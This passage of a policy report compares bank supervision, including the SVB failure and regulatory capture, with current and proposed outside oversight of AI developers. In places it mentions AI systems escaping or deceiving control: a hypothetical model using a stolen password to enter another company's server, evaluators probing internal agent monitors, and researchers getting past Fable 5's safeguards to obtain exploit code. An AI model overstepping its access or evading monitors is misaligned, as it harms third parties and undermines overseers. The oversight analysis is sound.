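| Default rate the bank reports | Risk weight from its model | Capital without the floor | Capital with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47% | €3.3 billion | €3.3 billion |
| 1% | 30% | €2.1 billion | €2.54 billion |
| 0.75% | 25% | €1.7 billion | €2.54 billion |

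If the true rate is 1%, reporting 0.75% would save the bank about €0.4 billion without the floor and nothing with it. But if the true rate is 2%, reporting 1% would save it €1.2 billion without the floor and about €0.75 billion with it. The floor removes only part of the reward for underestimating risk, so supervisors still have to check the models.

The floor also makes the rules less sensitive to real differences in risk. A bank whose borrowers default at a true rate of 0.75% has to hold as much capital as one whose borrowers default at 1%, so banks have less reason to prefer safer borrowers. And because the floor applies to a bank's total assets, the bank can still use a very low weight for mortgages if its models give high enough weights to its other loans.

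### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners had access to Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) for years before it failed in March 2023. The bank served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size within a few years. Tarullo reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry.

SVB had put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds. Their average duration, a measure of sensitivity to interest rates, was 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in rates would cut their value by roughly 6%. Rates rose quickly in 2022. SVB reported $15 billion of equity at the end of that year, but it would have reported about minus $3 billion if it had valued its bonds at market prices.

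The rules let SVB ignore these losses unless it sold the bonds, so its official capital ratios remained well above the minimum. On March 8 it announced that it had sold some of the bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, and regulators closed it that morning.

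The Fed published its own review of SVB's failure in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review primarily blamed SVB's managers, but also found that supervisors had not appreciated how serious the bank's problems were and had not made it fix the ones they found quickly enough. When it failed, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

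The examiners had found weaknesses in how SVB managed its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors on demand) more than a year before the run. In July 2022 the bank failed its own liquidity stress test. Tarullo writes that supervisors may have accepted its explanation that the shortfall was "operational" rather than "real", and they took no action. When SVB's models gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of reducing its risk. It also gave up its protection against rising interest rates, and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. In November 2022 the examiners issued a finding about how it modelled interest-rate risk. They also planned to downgrade its rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

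More access would probably not have saved SVB, since outside analysts already knew about the losses on its bonds. The examiners focused on the bank's procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to whether it could survive a run. The Fed's review also reported that staff had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Michelle Bowman, then a governor of the Fed and now its vice chair for supervision, criticised the review because a small internal team had prepared it without involving the other governors.

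Accounts of a failure tend to make every earlier decision look worse. Tarullo warns that some choices may have seemed reasonable at the time, and that outsiders can't tell whether individual examiners raised concerns and lost the argument. He still thinks the response to the changed assumptions was inexcusably weak.

### Regulatory capture

When supervisors act slowly, people often suspect regulatory capture, the tendency of an overseer to serve the firms it oversees rather than the public. Capture can be material, as when an examiner goes easy on a bank because she hopes to work there, or an agency wants to keep a bank that pays it fees. It can also be cultural, even if nobody expects a reward. Supervisors who spend years talking to clever, confident bankers may start to see risks the way the bankers do and to feel that awkward questions are unprofessional.

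The evidence that examiners go easy on banks to get jobs is fairly weak. In 2014 David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi studied the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them moved to banks when enforcement was tougher. This suggests banks hire them because they know the rules, not to reward leniency. Tarullo adds that a bank looking for good staff would presumably prefer a rigorous examiner to a lenient one.

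There is more reason to worry about agencies' interests. Hirtle and colleagues cite research showing that banks switching between state and national charters typically get a better rating from their new supervisor. An agency that depends on fees from banks might rate them generously to attract them, but a bank might also switch because its old supervisor was too harsh.

The best-known evidence of cultural capture comes from inside the New York Fed. After the 2008 crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. In 2014 journalists published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while examining Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed. In them, her colleagues seemed reluctant to confront the bank. Segarra said her managers had fired her for refusing to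 soften a finding, which the New York Fed denied. These accounts are disturbing, but a few interviews and recordings can't show how common the problem is.

Regulators have tried several remedies:

- **Rotation.** The New York Fed's five-year limit on supervising the same bank costs some expertise, but fresh examiners can be effective. The staff who flew in to help the Dallas office in 1986 had no experience of the associations there, and risk-taking stopped rising anyway.
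- **Alternating examiners.** Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks. In 2014 Lucca, Seru, Trebbi and Sumit Agarwal found that federal examiners downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state examiners. They found no sign that hopes of a job explained the states' leniency. Concern for the local economy and, to some extent, a lack of resources explained it better.
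- **Cooling-off periods.** Since 2005, US law has barred a senior examiner from working for a bank within a year of leaving the agency if she recently supervised that bank. She can still join one of its competitors, and the rule does nothing about cultural capture.
- **Cross-bank reviews.** These make it harder for one bank to excuse a bad practice, but since April 2026 the Fed's staff have needed specific approval for each one.
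- **Peer review.** For the eight American banking groups that regulators consider important to the global financial system, committees of supervisors from different regional Reserve Banks, together with economists and market specialists, discuss each team's work. A supervisor can raise a half-formed worry there without staking her reputation on it. Tarullo thinks this is better than the system for other banks, but participants have told him that it became somewhat rigid, and extending it to thousands of banks would take far more skilled staff than the agencies have.

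### The dispute over American supervision

Since 2025 American officials have been trying to confine examiners to material financial risk. In October 2025 two of the three federal banking agencies proposed a narrower definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal basis for many orders to banks. The practice would generally have to be likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition. The Fed did not join the proposal, but Bowman has said its policies follow the same standard.

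Bowman argues that examiners have spent too much time on processes and documentation. In June 2025 she pointed out that about two thirds of large banking firms had unsatisfactory ratings, although most met the Fed's expectations for capital and liquidity. If examiners criticise nearly everything, banks can't tell which criticisms matter. SVB also supports her argument, since its examiners produced a long list of findings and still failed to deal with the danger that destroyed it. Officials also reasonably complain about fairness, because a bank should be able to know what the law requires without guessing an examiner's preferences.

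Tarullo, who led the Fed's work on bank supervision after the 2008 crisis, agrees with part of this. He thinks examiners sometimes issue findings on minor matters to show their superiors that they are busy, and insist on a "best practice" when the bank's own method works just as well. He also says supervisors shouldn't use their discretion to raise capital requirements indirectly. But he calls the focus on material financial risk "badly misguided".

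His main objection is that a bank's processes determine whether its capital figures reflect its risk. Under the first Basel rules, for example, a bank needed capital for a promise to lend money only if the promise lasted more than a year, so banks made many promises that lasted just under a year. Their ratios looked fine, but the risk was greater than the rules had assumed. Tarullo has heard that some banks now privately assure customers that they will honour credit lines that are officially "uncommitted", a practice that only someone inside the bank is likely to notice.

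In practice, the two sides differ in how early they would let an examiner act. If she finds that a bank skipped income checks on 40 of 200 mortgages in Florida, and all 200 borrowers are still paying, she will struggle to show that the practice is likely to do material harm. By the time she can show it, the bank may have made thousands more of these loans. The associations in the Little Rock case, the German banks and SVB all had official figures that made them look safer than they were, which favours Tarullo's side. But a sensible definition of material risk would have covered SVB's bond losses, so the effect of the new standard depends heavily on how officials apply it.

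Tarullo also argues that supervision will fail from time to time even under officials who want it to be strict. He gives several reasons:

- Voters and politicians like easy credit until a crisis comes. When the agencies proposed guidance on commercial property lending in 2006, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would harm growth. More than 500 banks failed over the following years, many after heavy losses on these loans.
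- A bank will complain if its supervisor is too strict, but usually nobody outside can see when the supervisor is too lenient. Officials can therefore loosen supervision without the public debate that a change in the rules would require.
- The job has become harder. The combined assets of the five largest American banking groups rose from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, and these groups now do much more complicated trading.
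- Senior officials who want rigorous supervision draw up lists of priorities. An examiner who works through the list is safe, whereas one who neglects it to pursue an unlisted danger risks a reprimand. Examiners have told Tarullo that a bank failure always seems unlikely, but the career cost of ignoring their superiors is immediate.

The last of these explains how supervisors can bother banks with trivial demands and also miss the risk that ruins them. This problem can occur even when no one is corrupt or friendly with the bank, so rotation and cooling-off periods wouldn't fix it.

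In June 2026 the Supreme Court increased the political pressure on bank supervisors by striking down the law that protected the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, from being fired at will. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the two banking agencies besides the Fed, though the Fed itself may be exempt. Officials whom a president can fire at will have more reason to favour immediate lending over long-term stability.

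Tarullo wants to keep supervision, because rules strict enough to replace it would probably reduce lending a great deal or push it into less regulated firms, though he thinks a moderate rise in capital requirements may be justified. He considers the use of artificial intelligence the most promising long-term reform. A model with access to confidential supervisory files would look for unusual risks at each bank, examiners would have to investigate what it flagged, and their superiors would have to record whether they accepted the examiners' conclusions. Career concerns would not affect what the model flagged, but somebody would still have to act on its warnings. A statistical model at the Fed in Washington had indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB, and there is no public record of anyone following it up.

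## What can outsiders see inside AI developers today, and what would new laws add?

A bank examiner can ask for any file in the bank. In the United States, no outsider has a similar standing right at an AI developer, so evaluators see mostly what each company agrees to show them.

### Testing on the developer's terms

Most outside scrutiny happens in the last weeks before a release. The developer gives a government institute or a private evaluator access to a nearly finished model, usually over the internet. The evaluators give the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how far it gets. The main government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. They jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, under their earlier names.

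The developer decides how long evaluators can test a model and what else they learn about it. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testing from months to days. That August, the non-profit evaluator METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model, but METR had to take those answers largely on trust. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication, whereas a financial auditor may not let a client edit the audit opinion.

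Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026 and concluded that outside scrutiny of AI companies was less rigorous than scrutiny of corporate accounts or consumer product safety. The best existing practice was close to the lowest of the four assurance levels they propose, a time-limited check of particular systems. These checks mostly covered how a model behaved and revealed much less about how the company had trained it, who had access to the weights, or what the model was doing inside the company.

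Some evaluators have had deeper access. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes versions of their models without the usual safeguards, and confidential details of how those safeguards worked. This let the testers look for weak points directly, and they found several that the companies then fixed. Later that year METR read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work, and published criticisms of it.

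METR got more access to the companies in 2026. One of its researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found new vulnerabilities. In a pilot early in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and confidential information so it could judge whether the companies' own AI agents might escape the companies' control. This work is much closer to bank supervision than to a pre-release test, because it examines a risk that exists even if the company never sells the model.

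The companies can still refuse any of this, as Anthropic did in September when it turned down British testing of its latest model. An evaluator who depends on an invitation has some reason to avoid offending the company, much as an auditor has reason to avoid losing a client. Nobody has measured how strong that effect is among AI evaluators.

The US government has also begun reviewing models before release, under a framework that followed an executive order in June. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only selected companies would see the details. The review reportedly lasts 30 days, during which the model stays in a high-security environment and even the developer's employees have limited access (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). If so, the review covers internal deployment,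 which most proposals for testing before release ignore. But outsiders can't tell what the government examines, what would make it object, or whether it treats all developers alike.

### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has the strongest formal powers now in force. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose" models, and adds further duties for models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

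The Commission's AI Office can proceed in three steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that the Act makes every provider keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation covers the model's design, its training process and where its data came from. For models with systemic risk, it also covers the company's own tests and their results.
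2. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also appoint independent experts to do the work, so the developer doesn't choose its examiner.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the company to comply or to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

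A company that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €50 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

Article 91 gives what AI evaluators call outside-the-box access, and Article 92 could extend to white-box access. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but its phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough that the Commission could reasonably ask to study a model's internal activity. Neither article lets officials work from the company's offices or question its staff under oath, as American bank examiners can, so the AI Office has to know enough to request the right documents.

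The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the European market. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write its own software, and the model uses a stolen password to get into another company's server. The developer could argue that the model was still in development and therefore outside the Act, and the Commission could reply that the duty to manage systemic risk begins during training. Courts haven't settled this, so the Commission's power over internal deployment is uncertain.

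A voluntary code of practice fills part of the gap for companies that sign it. They agree to send the AI Office a risk report when they release a model, and normally to use independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta has refused.

The Commission therefore works more like a regulator of products already on sale than like the FDA in premarket approval. A company doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission can order a recall afterwards, but a recall does little good if the company has published the weights and thousands of people have copied them.

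### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to do the following:

- They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it.
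- When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
- They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger.

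The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but must keep the full version for five years.

None of this gives an outsider the right to look at a model, a log or an internal email. The state receives documents that the developer has written about itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to verify their claims. In the law itself, the reliance on companies is easier to find than the means of verification. California's attorney general can sue a company that misleads the public, but someone has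 to notice first. That person may well be an employee, which would fit what Dyck and colleagues found about corporate fraud.

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the state laws generally require actual harm before an event counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. The stolen-password case would have hurt nobody, so the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the company's own monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the state might learn of the episode only from a quarterly summary, or not at all.

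New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an AI office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks in New York and has staff who know how to examine secretive companies. The office will receive reports and can make rules, but the Act doesn't station examiners inside developers or require developers to hire an auditor.

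Both laws require disclosure, as financial regulation does, but not an audit. Still, a published framework gives a future auditor something definite to check. Ziosi also values the laws for producing evidence that later policy can use, and reports that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

### Auditors by December 31

In early December 2026 the White House announced that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies had signed an accord with the administration in September, and the December deadline came from a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force, according to Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*.

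*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the accord's commitments. By December 31, each company should have an internal team to monitor model safety, an external auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls. By January 31, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review whether it is complying with the accord.

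The White House published these dates in a statement on X. They are voluntary, so a company that misses one breaks no law. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet its commitment by signing a contract on December 30, even if the auditor has not started work.

The scope seems fairly narrow too. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the statement as saying the internal controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That would cover the stolen password, but it might not cover whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The published commitments also don't specify which records the auditor may see, whose standards it will apply, or whether anyone outside the company will learn what it finds.

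Financial auditors use standards set outside the company they audit, but under the pledge each company will set its own minimum standards, a month after hiring the auditor to review them. The pledge might still be important because it gets six rival companies to give an outside auditor access at about the same time, and it could create a market for AI auditors before any law requires audits. If Congress later passes a bill that requires audits, the companies will find it harder to argue that auditing is impossible.

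### FRONTIER: a licensed verifier

The main federal bills go well beyond this. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted together in the summer of 2026. Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has not formally joined her.

The July text of Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up two separate checks. A developer would have to hire an auditor every year if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. The auditor would report whether the company had followed its own published safety framework, and would assess its internal controls. This is attestation, much as in a financial audit, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily by following it.

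The second check deals with this problem. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's actual practices were good enough, covering internal use as well as released models.

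The developer would be legally required to give both an auditor and an IVO timely access to the records, staff, systems and other information they reasonably needed. It could require an auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying. It would have less freedom to restrict an IVO, since security measures would have to be "narrowly tailored" and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. This reporting requirement works much like the threat of a qualified audit opinion.

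After an IVO starts work, the process would run like this:

1. The IVO sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months. It lists any weaknesses and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
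4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the department its own account along with the IVO's opinion.

If the IVO later learned that a favourable finding was no longer true, it would have seven days to report this. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The department could read the full report and its supporting material on request.

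The developer chooses and pays the IVO, the arrangement that failed badly in Gujarat. The bill tries to reduce the risk by requiring officials to find that an IVO is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Officials could also order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an earlier finding. These assessments would resemble the surprise readings that engineers took at the factory chimneys, but the July text doesn't require officials to order any. For the annual audit, the bill bans payments that depend on the result, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

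The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This would give IVOs a strong reason to be strict, and it is a harsher penalty than any an accounting firm faces over a single bad audit. I suspect it would also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every weakness they could think of, and Silicon Valley Bank failed despite a long list of supervisory findings.

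The threat of lawsuits helps to discipline financial auditors, but the bill would mostly remove that threat for IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The sponsors may have thought that no firm would take the job if a single mistake could make it liable for thousands of deaths, and they may be right.

The July text sets a permissive standard. A developer's protection is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects its model to produce $100 billion of benefits, and there is a 1% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but the people at risk from a drug's side effects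 are mostly those who might benefit from it, whereas a pandemic that an AI model helped to start could kill people who had never used the model.

FRONTIER doesn't require approval before release. A bad report would put pressure on a developer, and officials could write rules that make some corrections mandatory, but the main power to stop a model is the emergency order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The FDA's clinical hold is similar but has a much lower threshold, because the FDA can stop a trial without finding that a catastrophe is imminent.

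The FRONTIER Act's incident rules are stricter than California's. A developer would have to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so the government would probably learn of the stolen password in that time. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) confirms that large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and that violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a full year of maximum penalties would be about 0.7% of that revenue.

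Employees are a useful source of information, and the bill would let them report incidents to the government confidentially. But it wouldn't stop a company from firing an employee if it found out about the report. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, the July text dropped the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft by the same sponsors.

### MONITOR: permission before release

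Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in September that putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas, and that the law should require this of every company (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). His MONITOR Act followed around the start of December.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), MONITOR would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs) to evaluate models. But FRONTIER would let a developer release a model during a dispute with its IVO, whereas MONITOR would block release until the government agreed.

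That makes MONITOR the closest of the bills to premarket approval. An important difference is that the FDA's own statisticians re-analyse a sponsor's data, while private organisations would do much of the equivalent work under MONITOR. The FDA does something similar on a small scale for some lower-risk devices, where an accredited private reviewer examines the application and the agency makes the final decision. The riskiest devices aren't eligible for this kind of review.

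The approval requirement applies at release, so its effect depends heavily on how the government treats a model that a developer uses only internally. A drug stored in a laboratory does not harm the public, but the model with the stolen password had broken into someone's server before anyone applied to release it.

### SAFE AI: government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act deals with this directly. Its sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline in November and then a discussion draft.

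Under Hashim and colleagues' proposal, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the owner of the server that was broken into.

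This combines two of the three precedents. The resident evaluators resemble the Federal Reserve's on-site teams, while the tests and the power to block resemble the FDA's. The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow, or how many resources it puts into building new models, a power that neither precedent includes. The Fed's order against Wells Fargo comes closest, but it was a punishment for one bank.

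In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry should police itself and that AI companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy, in milder terms, wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used.

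SAFE AI needs more from the government than the other bills do. Evaluators who work inside a company need technical skills that its competitors will pay a great deal for, and the New York Fed's experience suggests they would have to rotate to stay independent. But because the evaluators would work for the government, the developer couldn't replace one who found too many problems.

### California's AB 1

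On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes safety standards, emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The bill most relevant to outsiders' access to AI developers is AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement Act.

AB 1 would rebuild SB 53 around evaluators embedded in the developers, which would supply the verification the current law mostly lacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a detailed reading of the bill, says it would also strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. The bill would lower the size threshold from 10^26 calculations to 10^25, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The bill's author is Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs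 a state assembly committee, and the assembly's speaker and the state's attorney general back it.

Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 and expects something like it to pass. He also endorses the more aggressive SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power that a developer can use for AI research and could set speed limits on capabilities. He says he wouldn't have endorsed it a year ago. Of the three precedents, AB 1 most resembles bank supervision, because its evaluators would be present while the company works, rather than arriving once a year like financial auditors or waiting for an application like the FDA.

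### How the proposals compare

Some earlier proposals would require less. The blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June would make evaluation before release mandatory but wouldn't let the evaluators block the release. This resembles a financial audit in which the company can publish its accounts whatever the auditor thinks of them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews the blueprint provision by provision.

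Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that by September Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. The July version of FRONTIER would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws. None of the three bills before Congress in December would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, so AB 1 could take effect alongside any of them.

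| | How outsiders get in | What the government can stop | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Officials demand documents, then may evaluate the model | A model on the EU market, through restriction or recall | Supervision, but from a distance |
| SB 53 and RAISE | They read what the developer reports | Nothing directly; the state can seek penalties | Company disclosure without an audit |
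| SI Force commitments | The developer hires an auditor | Nothing | Financial audit without a common standard |
| FRONTIER (July text) | Auditors and licensed verifiers have a right to records, staff and systems | Development, release or internal use, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Financial audit, with an emergency brake |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations evaluate models | Any covered release, until it gives approval | Premarket approval |
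| SAFE AI (draft) | Government evaluators work inside the company | A release that seems unacceptably dangerous | Bank supervision combined with premarket approval |
| AB 1 | Evaluators work inside the company | The bill has emergency shutdown provisions | Bank supervision |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Even if SAFE AI passed soon, it wouldn't put examiners inside developers quickly, because most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem.

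FRONTIER's July timetable could be slower still. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs. Once it had licensed an IVO with room for new clients, the largest developers would have a year to hire one, which would have up to six months to deliver its first report. If the department issued the first licence on the day it finished the rules, the first report could arrive two years after the bill became law.

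## Could an approval gate built for drugs work for AI models?

An approval gate would require a developer to test a new AI model and get the government's permission before releasing it, as the MONITOR Act proposes. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended one in 2023, after interviewing 20 experts and comparing AI models with the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices. It concluded that the most capable models were at least as complex as those devices, more novel, and potentially as harmful. It wants the gate to come before a general-purpose model is released, because a flaw in the model can spread to every product that other companies build on it.

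The main argument for a gate is that a company would have to show that its model is safe enough before selling it. Otherwise, officials who suspect that a model is dangerous have to prove it while the company keeps selling. The AI Now Institute adds that rich technology companies often treat fines as a normal business expense, which they could hardly do with a ban on selling their newest product. It also wants companies to show that their products work. A company selling an AI tutor, for example, might have to show that pupils learn more with it.

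The AI Now Institute doesn't endorse an "FDA for AI", and it disagrees with the Ada Lovelace Institute about where approval would work. It thinks FDA methods suit particular uses of AI, where a regulator can define what safe and effective mean. To approve the general-purpose model underneath, regulators would have to identify every possible harm in advance, which may be impossible. This is a serious objection, but a gate that covered only particular uses would miss some of the greatest dangers, such as a model's ability to break into computers, which is dangerous whatever use the model is sold for.

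### The summer of 2026

The US government came close to operating an approval gate in the summer of 2026, although Congress had never created one. On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack computers, and it let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were capable enough to need special attention. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other outside partners. The order explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

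On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both under export controls, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported. The controls barred access for anyone outside the United States and for foreign nationals inside it, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

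The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, officials concluded that people would soon find ways to unlock the hacking abilities that Anthropic itself had called dangerous. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported a concern that China could exploit or copy Mythos if it gained access. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

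Anthropic disputed the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that all eight of the other models Anthropic tested, including one of its own smaller models, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had argued that recalling models over such narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the new safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

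OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began on June 26 with a small group of customers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile users got the model. By July 8 the administration had cleared a broad release.

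OpenAI said this kind of government access process shouldn't become "the long-term default". In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the Senate for an agency that could license powerful AI and revoke those licences.

These events support the AI Now Institute's claim about leverage. Within 18 days of losing its market, Anthropic had built a new safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff to help test them. But the FDA has both a veto and tests that firms know about in advance, while in June the government had only a veto.

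The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains of AI models that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". It opposes FDA-style approval for AI, but considers improvised approval worse in some ways, because the FDA must decide on technical grounds that a company can predict and contest. When the FDA stops a drug trial, it has to explain why in writing within 30 days. By contrast, Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and that officials described their evidence only verbally.

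Cato also fears that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the same concern and notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over another matter. The paper accepts that the controls may have been legitimate. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that even if the controls were justified, the government shouldn't have had to improvise with laws that weren't written for AI. Anthropic itself supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and fair.

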